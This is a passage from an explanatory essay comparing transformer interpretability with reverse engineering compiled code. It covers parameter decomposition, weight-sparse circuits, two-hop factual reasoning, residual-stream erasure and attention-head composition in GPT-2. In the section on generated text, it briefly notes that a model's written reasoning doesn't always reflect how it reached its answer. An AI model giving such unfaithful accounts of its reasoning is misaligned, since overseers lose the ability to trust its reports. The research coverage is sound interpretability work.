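For the same number of active parts, VPD preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's final predictions, as VPD is, and the best of them outperformed VPD under the conditions they were trained for. But their errors rose several-fold, sometimes more than tenfold, when each transcoder's input was switched between the original activations and ones already altered by earlier transcoders. VPD's results hardly changed. The transcoders had apparently learned to correct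 each other's errors, which helps prediction but makes them a poor guide to the original layers.

Larger transcoders also tend to divide one unit into several narrower ones. But VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, by the count in this test, as the number available increased eightfold. This suggests that its divisions don't depend on how many subcomponents the researcher allows.

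Decomposing the same trained model with different random seeds gave less reassuring results. The team matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for those they write, where 1 would mean identical directions. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, because the read and write directions must both match. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81.

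The seeds in this test were for the decomposition, so the result doesn't show whether separately trained models contain the same parts. It raises the more basic question of whether a single model has one correct set of parts. The team thinks there may be many equally faithful decompositions. If so, an analyst could still explain the model with any one of them, but a catalogue of subcomponents would depend partly on the run that produced it. Disassemblers also produce conflicting results about functions, but for most compiled code the compiler's records can resolve the conflict.

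### Editing a subcomponent by hand

A reverse engineer can test an understanding of some code by changing one instruction and predicting the effect. The Goodfire team made a similar edit to a subcomponent in layer 2 that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, but not to colons elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, `:o`.

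For comparison, the team made the same change by fine-tuning, which adjusts weights using examples. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the text around emoticons, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The team calls the emoticon edit cherry-picked, because the model had a few subcomponents that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. Still, the edit shows that the team had correctly identified when this subcomponent acts and what it writes.

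Christensen and Smith had earlier tried SPD on GPT-2 small with two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing a direction that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and barely affected the basketball sentence. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. But a decomposition fitted to two sentences can't show what else the directions it found do.

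The Goodfire team lists several more limits. An adversary given 20 steps to search for harmful removals changed the predictions moderately, but with 160 steps it severely degraded them. The researchers don't know how much resistance a good decomposition needs, since a powerful enough adversary can exploit harmless noise. Their diagrams of information flow show how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a particular prompt, but not the rule connecting them, so nobody could run the diagrams as programs. Their method for grouping subcomponents also misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions in the text.

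### Two meanings of modularity

VPD assumes that networks are modular. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a network without modularity couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units. Olah, by contrast, thought understandable variables were essential and modularity was secondary. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, because "modularity" has a different meaning in each.

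The Goodfire team calls a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Olah was thinking of larger units, like the functions in a program. A program written as one giant function would not be modular in his sense, but it could be in Goodfire's, because its branches would run different instructions on different inputs. Olah also expected good features to provide a finer modularity, which is close to what Goodfire needs.

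A transformer has no branches to skip, so the claim is that most of its arithmetic makes no difference to any one prediction. The finding of 205 subcomponents per token gives this some support, but removing the others raises the loss, so the separation is incomplete.

Disagreement remains about where to start. Olah would start with the variables, while VPD starts with the weights and then uses each subcomponent's read direction to suggest a possible variable. Neither approach finds Olah's larger modules directly. The Goodfire team has a method for grouping subcomponents but rarely used it in its analyses.

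### Training networks to have fewer connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the stream.

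To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while every other part was held at its average activation. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

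The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit uses only part of this head, one channel to find the mark and one to copy its type.

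These two neurons and two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes, and some of the circuit's nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. Sparse training therefore produces a boundary that an analyst can trace by hand, but the boundary is not closed like a C function's.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then leave out the second bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the removal tests alone, because the explanation predicted a mistake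 that nobody had been looking for.

Sparsity makes a model of a given size worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with connections that translate between the two, but call those results preliminary.

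In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether single weights in such models have describable roles. They removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model describe the places in a text where the removal changed the predictions. The description could apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the description applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover no more than 25%.

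| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop for Pythia-70m shows how easily a description can fit by chance. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the stricter test. For the weights that passed, the description covers when the weight matters but not what it contributes in those cases.

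### The four questions applied to network functions

Engineers set the boundaries of attention heads, and training determines what they do. The boundaries of subcomponents depend partly on training and partly on VPD, which favors small, rarely needed parts. In sparse models, researchers limit the number of connections, and training determines which ones remain.

The boundaries between attention heads are exact in every transformer of the same design, but heads with the same number can do different jobs in different models. The detailed findings about subcomponents come from one small language model, and repeated decompositions of that model only partly agree. Sparse training has worked for more than one model, all of them small.

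Listing the heads takes almost no work. VPD needed 400,000 training steps. Judging by the published dimensions, its helper network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. Gao and colleagues trained a special model, isolated circuits automatically, and then spent roughly a day on each circuit they interpreted. A tool like FunSeeker finds the functions in an ordinary binary in about a second because the compiler has already separated them.

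An analyst can infer from a head's boundary which weights belong to it and how much of the stream it can read or write, but not what it does. A subcomponent lets the analyst tell when the model depends on it, at least on text like that used for the decomposition. Only the bracket-counting circuit gave an analyst a rule that correctly predicted the result on inputs nobody had tried, which is close to what a decompiled function provides.

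## Two-step questions: computing without call and return

A compiled program needs only one copy of a function, however many places use it. Suppose a program has a function `lookup`, which takes a name and a relation and returns another name. To find the spouse of the performer of the song "Imagine", the program calls it twice:

```
                      ; rdi holds the address of the text "Imagine"
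mov  esi, PERFORMER   ; which relation to look up
call lookup           ; rax now holds the address of "John Lennon"
mov  rdi, rax         ; the result becomes the next argument
mov  esi, SPOUSE
call lookup           ; rax now holds the address of "Yoko Ono"
```

Both calls run the same instructions. Each call has its own return address and stack frame, so `lookup` can return to a different place each time and keep each call's local data separate. An analyst who has worked out what `lookup` does therefore understands both steps and every other call to it in the program.

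A standard transformer can't reuse its weights like this within one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from the input text to the scores for the next token. At each position, every layer runs once, in a fixed order. Researchers have studied the consequences with two-hop questions, such as the one about "Imagine". In that question, John Lennon is called the bridge entity because he links the two facts.

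### Why the order of the layers matters

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses an example to explain why a model can know two facts and still be unable to combine them. Suppose the model recalls in layer 20 that John Lennon performed "Imagine", but the weights that connect him with Yoko Ono are in layer 10. Layer 10 has already run by the time "John Lennon" appears in the residual stream.

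Attention to other positions doesn't remove this limit. A head in layer 10 reads each earlier position as it was when layer 10 began, before layer 20 added anything to it. To answer in one pass, the model needs the fact about Lennon's marriage in a layer after the one where his name appears. If other questions require that fact in early layers, the model may need two copies of it.

### Where each step happens

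In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for the two steps in six language models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and for each model removed the questions it could answer by a shortcut. For example, if a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the corresponding two-hop question for that model, because the model might associate the song directly with her.

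To find out what a vector in the residual stream represents, the researchers used a different prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's vector with the one under study and let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the vector identified him.

They found the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. It usually appeared there in early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable in these questions. The last column covers questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately.

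| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Final answer | Wrong answers that a later vector could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

The last column comes from a test called back-patching. Biran and colleagues recorded the vector at the last token in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into the same position in an earlier layer. The early layers could then process a result that had originally appeared too late for them to use. They also tried this at the last token of "Imagine". Across both positions, back-patching could correct between 32% and 66% of each model's wrong answers.

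This is good evidence that early layers can sometimes do a lookup that later layers can't. But the percentages are upper limits, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some successes could be luck. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical for answering questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

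The timing of the steps gives weaker support. If late lookups cause the errors, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer on questions the model gets wrong. It did in four of the six models, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

In questions with more than two steps, the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than an intermediate one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, with questions of up to four steps. In the four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity became readable at the last token of the question's subject only at layer 5.6. The paper found no such reversal in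 two-step questions.

An answer that appears before the bridge entity can't have been computed from it. Liu and colleagues think the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. When the researchers disturbed this early recall, the correct answer became less likely, so the recall seems to contribute to the result.

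This is consistent with the argument about layer order, which is only that a layer can't use a result that doesn't exist yet. But it means that a sequence of two lookups is a poor general description of how models answer such questions. If an analyst finds the right answer in an early layer, it might be a guess, which has no real equivalent in the two calls to `lookup`.

### Whether larger models can combine new facts

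Questions about famous people are a poor test of this ability, because the training data may contain the combined answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented facts about who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts and on two-step questions about some of the people, then tested them on two-step questions about the others.

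All four answered well when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. If the order of the layers had been the only obstacle and the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs of facts should have been in the right order by luck. The researchers also trained Llama to store the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but its immediate answers remained close to chance.

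The same models can combine facts under other conditions. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on invented facts, such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. Llama answered about 20% correctly without writing out any steps first, and it could not have memorized the combined answers. It could state over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it failed many questions for which it could state both facts.

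Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of the people also appeared in two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of somebody's friend without naming the friend. With the best mixture of training texts, a small model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about the people in those statements. For people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% with every mixture, even when the model had learned 97% of the single facts. In a separate test without the two-step statements, accuracy was about 1% at all three model sizes, from 124 million to 774 million parameters.

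Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1% or 2%, whoever the question was about. A program that can call `lookup` twice can call it a third time without any change to `lookup`. The result suggests that the models had learned to answer two-step questions about particular people but had not learned a general routine for combining facts.

Larger models have similar trouble even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. In the test, three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. When asked for a birth year from the second group, most models did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but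 adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of this advantage.

These were base models, without the later training that companies use to improve reasoning. Balesni and colleagues got better results by putting invented facts in the prompt of Llama 3 8B Instruct than they had from fine-tuning. For questions about the real world, they found signs that the gap between immediate and written-out answers shrinks as models grow, though memorized answers could explain some of this. The most capable model in these controlled experiments was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results don't establish how well the strongest models of 2026 can combine facts internally.

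### Two copies of the same fact

A model might get around the layer order by storing each fact twice. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compared three ways of answering questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?":

```
one reusable lookup:      f(f(Bob, mother), boss)
two separate lookups:     f2(f1(Bob, mother), boss)
one table of answers:     h(Bob, mother, boss)
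```

With 1,000 people and 17 relations, there are 17,000 single facts to store. Each answer is one of 1,000 people, which takes about 10 bits to specify, so a reusable lookup needs roughly 170,000 bits. Two separate lookups need twice as much. A table with an answer for every person and pair of relations needs about 2.9 million bits.

Earlier research had found that transformers can store around 2 bits of facts per parameter. Johnston and colleagues trained small models until they stopped improving, estimated how much information each had stored under the three hypotheses, and checked which estimate came closest to that limit. Two separate lookups fitted best when the models answered immediately. When the models named the intermediate person first, the results fitted a single reusable lookup.

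The models' mistakes were also consistent with two lookups. Every model saw all the facts in single-step questions during training, but it could use a fact as the second step only if it had also seen that fact as a second step in training. In a program, by contrast, `lookup` works the same way whether a name came from the user or from another call.

The evidence is indirect, though. The models had at most 15 million parameters, and the storage estimate depends on the 2-bit limit, which Johnston and colleagues didn't reproduce exactly. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the intermediate person in the models' activations, but the results hardly differed between models that seemed to combine facts and models that seemed to memorize answers.

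Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a possible reason why single-step questions don't create a second copy. In their eight-layer transformer, the lower layers had usually found the answer to a single-step question by layer 5. The upper layers only converted that answer into an output, so they didn't need to learn the fact. When the researchers trained the upper layers directly on the missing facts, using internal vectors as input, they in effect added the second copy, and the model became much better at two-step questions that needed those facts.

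### Results in the wrong format

In the machine code for the "Imagine" question, the instruction `mov rdi, rax` moves the result of one call to the place where the next call reads its argument. The calling convention specifies both places, so a compiler can always produce this instruction. A network has no published rule that makes a result usable as an input.

Balesni and colleagues suspect this causes some of the failures. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce a vector that makes "Hay" the likely next token. To look up Hay's birthplace, a later layer may need a different vector, like the one the model produces when it reads "Hay" in a question. The researchers speculate that this could explain why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help.

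*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a training method aimed at this mismatch. In addition to single facts, the model is trained on examples whose input and correct output are the same bridge entity. This is meant to align the two forms of the name, which would partly serve the same function as `mov rdi, rax`.

### Magin's remark about inlining

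Compilers inline functions more often than Florian Magin suggested in his comment on Nanda's notes. He wrote that they typically don't, to save space, and that analysts probably couldn't rely on this in a neural network. In the builds that Koo and colleagues compared, nearly half of the functions disappeared at the highest optimization level, probably mostly because of inlining. Magin's own example of a pattern that a tool should recognize was an inlined copy of `strcpy`, the C library's string-copying function.

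He was right that saving space is a reason to keep functions separate. Copying a large function into each of its many callers would make the program much bigger, so compilers usually leave such functions separate. These are also the functions where an analyst gains most from having to read the code only once.

His expectation about networks has held up better. If Johnston and colleagues are right, a transformer that combines facts in one pass has to repeat them in different layers, much as inlining repeats instructions in different places. But while a compiler's copies do the same thing because they come from the same source code, a network learns each copy from different examples, so one may contain facts that the other lacks. Correcting a fact in one set of layers could leave an outdated version in another.

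### Memory that nobody frees

Stack frames don't have a close counterpart in networks either. After `tag` returns, its text stays in memory for a while, but other functions can overwrite it without reading it first. A write replaces the old value, so writing 3 to a location that contains 5 leaves 3 there.

Parts of a network can only add to the residual stream, so if the stream's value along some direction is 5 and a head adds 3, the result is 8. To replace the 5 with 3, some part of the network must also add −5, so it must read or predict the old value. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some heads and neurons might erase old values this way to make room for new information.

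Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in a transformer with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a head's output b was still present in the stream a at later points:

```
projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)
```

The ratio is 1 when all of a head's output remains and 0 when none does. For head 2 in layer 0, it stayed near 1 through the next layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to the earlier head's output, and together they typically removed about 90% of it.

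To test whether these heads were responding to the earlier output, the researchers subtracted that output from what the six heads could copy. The heads then almost stopped writing in the opposite direction, and the ratio after layer 2 stayed at 0.91. So most of the removal depended on reading what the earlier head had written. The experiment doesn't show that other parts of the model then used the space, and it covers one head in one small model.

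Removal like this can still mislead an analyst. Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates how much more likely a head makes a particular next token by applying the unembedding matrix to the head's output. It assumes that the output stays in the stream until the end. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method estimated that head 2 made "bottom" more likely than "top". When the researchers replaced that head's input with unrelated text, the estimate barely changed, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to choose between the two words.

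Janiak and colleagues also compared the credit given to head 2 with that given to the later heads that remove its output. On average, those heads cancelled about 61% of head 2's apparent effect, so counting all of it would overstate the head's contribution. An analyst reading machine code can similarly mistake an old value on the stack for a current one, but can check whether a later instruction overwrites that address. In a network, the cancellation may be spread over several heads and may be incomplete.

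### What can take the place of a call

A transformer reuses the same weights at every position. If a prompt mentions two songs, the same layers can look up both performers, as a program would by calling one function twice with different arguments. But these lookups run in parallel, so neither can use the other's result in the same layer.

Generated text comes closer to call and return. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next forward pass through the embedding matrix, in the same form as a name in the question. Every layer can then use it, including the early layers that had already run when the model first worked out the name. This fits Balesni and colleagues' success with written-out steps and Johnston and colleagues' estimate that such models store each fact only once. Writing out the name also lets an analyst read the intermediate result, though a model's written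 reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

A looped transformer does this reuse inside the network by running a group of layers two or more times with the same weights, feeding each round's output into the next. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their model share weights with the lower four. Unlike the ordinary model, the looped model could use a fact as the second step even if it had seen that fact only on its own.

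That success may depend on how the model is trained. Controlled studies of two-step questions usually train a model only on the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained several model designs to predict every token and tested them on bridge entities that had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of these questions correctly.

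They then built looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second round as a token embedding, as if the model had written the name down. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on answers. When training covered every token, accuracy rose and then fell. The model could still recall both facts, but it got worse at using one of them as the second step. Zhang and Chen's result suggests that being able to run the same layers again isn't enough. A compiler emits a call because the source code specifies one, while training can move a network away from a reusable routine even after it has learned one.

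### The four questions applied to call and return

A standard transformer lacks call and return because its designers chose an architecture that runs each layer once per pass. Training determines where the model stores its facts, whether it stores them twice, and which heads remove old information. Designers can add loops, but they can't be sure that the trained model will use them.

Every standard transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, whatever its seed or training data. Where the two lookups happen varies more between models, with the bridge entity appearing about a seventh of the way through Pythia 12B and a third of the way through LLaMA 3 70B. The evidence that models store duplicate facts comes from small models trained on invented data, and the clearest example of information being removed from the residual stream involves a single attention head.

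An analyst can tell the order of the layers from the architecture without running the model. Finding a bridge entity takes many runs on each question, and back-patching takes more, because the analyst has to try different pairs of layers. A disassembler can list every direct call to `lookup` in a binary without running the program.

An analyst can infer from the layer order that, for any input, a lookup in layer 10 won't use a result that first appears in layer 20 of the same pass. But finding where a model stores a fact doesn't show that it has no other copy, and a correct answer to a single-step question doesn't show that the model can use the fact in a multi-step one. By contrast, someone who has identified `lookup` in a program can apply that knowledge wherever the program calls it.

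## How attention heads in GPT-2 pass information to each other

Attention heads depend on each other's results much as functions do. If they followed something like a calling convention, an analyst could look up what kind of information each direction of the residual stream carries. To look for such a convention, researchers need a group of heads whose exchanges they already understand. The best-studied group is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

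### A circuit for choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred it to "John", the subject, in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences generated from 15 templates. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

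The researchers worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on one of these sentences, but along one route they replaced a head's output with what the head produces for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the route mattered. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main route runs through these:

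| Class | Attends from | Attends to | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads | Second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads | Last token | Second "John" | Which name to avoid |
| Name-mover heads | Last token | "Mary" | A copy of "Mary" |

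The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when researchers remove the ordinary name movers (a case of self-repair).

The four S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries at the last token, so that the name movers attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues found that the heads do this with two signals, one containing the name itself and the other containing the position of its first occurrence. When they tested sentences in which one signal was correct and the other was reversed, both signals had an effect, but position had the greater one.

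The position signal works like a pointer, such as the buffer address that `tag` passes to `checksum`. The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John", although they don't attend to it and must get the information from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering only the position information in those earlier heads' outputs reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8% of that effect.

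The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when every other head was held at its average output. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. The largest gap they found was equal to 87% of the original preference, which suggests that the circuit is incomplete. They couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they mostly didn't examine the MLP layers.

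Their account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

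### Measuring a connection from the weights

Path patching takes many runs of the model. Elhage and colleagues had earlier proposed the composition score, which estimates from the weights alone how far one part reads the directions that another writes:

```
C = ||R W|| / (||R|| · ||W||)
```

The earlier part writes to the stream through the matrix W, and the later part reads from it through the matrix R. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the earlier part is a head, W is its OV matrix. A later head has three inputs, so there are three choices of R: the transposed QK matrix for its queries, the QK matrix for its keys, and the OV matrix for its values.

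The score is easiest to understand for matrices of rank one. If the writer only writes along a direction w and the reader only reads along a direction r, then C is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

```
C = |r · w| / (||r|| · ||w||)

w = (3, 4), r = (1, 0):     C = 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.6
w = (3, 4), r = (4, −3):    C = 0 / (5 × 5) = 0
```

In the second case, the reader receives nothing that the writer adds.

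Two random directions usually overlap slightly, so the score should be compared with a baseline. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between w and any d perpendicular axes sum to 1, so their average is 1/d. The mean of C² for a randomly oriented reader is therefore also 1/d, and the same holds for matrices of higher rank. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, so the chance level of C is 1/√768, or about 0.036.

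The score between two whole heads can be low even when they are strongly connected along one direction. Suppose a writing head and a reading head each use 64 directions of equal strength, with one direction matching perfectly and the rest overlapping only as much as chance would produce. The two heads then score about 0.039, hardly above chance. Scoring only the writing head's matching direction against the whole reading head gives 0.125.

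### Signals in one or two dimensions

This dilution may explain why, in *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that were known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The paper then split each head into 64 components using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, and scored the components separately.

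They tested one connection of each kind. Heads have two numbers, the layer and the position within it, both counted from 0.

| Input of the later head | Connection tested | Components that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | S-inhibition heads to name mover 9.9 | One or two per head |
| Value | Duplicate-token head 3.0 to S-inhibition heads | Two |
| Key | Previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 | None |

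In head 8.6, for example, one component's score with name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the head's average.

Removing the highest-scoring component from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. These reductions are modest, but the other S-inhibition heads were still working. Merullo and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest-scoring component in each of these heads, and the preference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 means full attention to "Mary". When they kept only each head's largest component, it fell to 0.04. The composition score therefore identified components that mattered for this task, which size alone did not do.

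They also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of a single direction. A large multiple of one sign made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and a large multiple of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. For this purpose, the direction works much like a register that can hold either "first" or "second".

Such a signal only partly determines the model's answer. When the researchers swapped the signals between closely matched sentences, the model's average preference for the right name fell by 97.5%, but its answer switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

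With more than two items, one direction isn't enough. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects to buy, then a second list with one object missing, and asked for the missing object. They could make the name mover attend to different places in the list by adjusting three components together. Each place corresponded to a region of the three-dimensional space, and at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the components to suit the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three. For lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. The researchers had to know where the answer was, so this isn't a practical way to answer the question, but it suggests that limited room in these directions contributes to the model's mistakes on long lists.

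The S-inhibition heads don't share one direction the way callers share an argument register, and reaching the middle of a list took several of their directions together. The model Pythia-160m has a similar mechanism, in which head 6.6 influences name mover 9.5 mainly through one component. An analyst who knew the GPT-2 circuit would know what kind of connection to look for in Pythia, but not which heads or directions to check.

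The decomposed score can also suggest connections that nobody has studied. Merullo and colleagues used it to find head 8.3, which connects strongly to name mover 9.9 but is not an S-inhibition head. Head 8.3 attends strongly from "eating" to an earlier "pork", but not from "drinking". They concluded that it probably helps the name mover find words that could plausibly come next. They found the head by analyzing the weights, but needed experiments on text to form an idea of what it does.

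### Mapping every possible connection

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) applied the composition score to whole models. It is a single-author preprint, and Wang had no part in the 2022 study. The map scores every pair of components in which one writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it. These components include attention heads, individual MLP neurons, and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion.

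For each pair, Wang calculated how much C² would vary if the two parts kept their strengths but had random orientations. In each of seven models, between 70% and 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. Many were below it, which means that the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than a randomly oriented head would. In GPT-2 small the split was:

| Input of the later head | Pairs well above chance | Pairs well below chance |
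|---|---|---|
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

Before training, only 2% to 3% of pairs lie that far from chance on either side. In two Pythia models with saved checkpoints, connections well above chance appeared within the first thousand training steps and connections well below chance appeared later, so training produces both. But a pair can be many standard deviations from chance and still have a weak connection, because random scores for whole heads vary very little. For the map, Wang kept only pairs that stood out from other trained pairs of the same type and layer distance. That left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small.

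An automatic method then divided these heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained two of the three name movers and all five of the model's induction heads, which help it copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. To test whether this community is responsible for such copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again, and measured how much better it predicted the second copy. Holding the 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7% of the improvement. Doing the same to similar sets of randomly chosen heads removed a median of 1.9%, and doing it to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%.

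This is a good result for a boundary drawn from weights alone, since the other 25 heads in the community clearly contribute. But Wang tested only one community, and chose it because its function was already known. The result doesn't show whether the other four communities correspond to anything the model does.

The map also shows that the strongest key connection into every induction head came from head 4.11, although Merullo and colleagues had found no outstanding component for this previous-token head. The two results are compatible if the connection is strong overall but spread over many directions. An analyst could then detect it from the weights but could not reduce it to one or two numbers.

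### Two directions that many heads share

A channel used by only one pair of heads would be less like a convention than one shared by most heads, so Wang looked for directions that most heads in a model use. The method adds up how strongly each direction connects to all the heads' matrices and to the token matrices, then keeps the ten directions with the highest totals. From these it selects the two most closely associated with a token's position and least associated with its identity. For the three GPT-2 models, the position information comes from the weights. The Pythia models have no matrix of position vectors, so Wang estimated the position information by running them on random tokens.

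If V is a matrix whose two columns are these directions, replacing x with x − VVᵀx deletes them from the stream. Wang did this before every layer and before the final output. The table compares the effect with deleting two directions chosen by activation PCA, a common alternative that finds the directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text. The loss is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm.

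| Model | Copying removed, map's directions | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Copying removed, activation PCA | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
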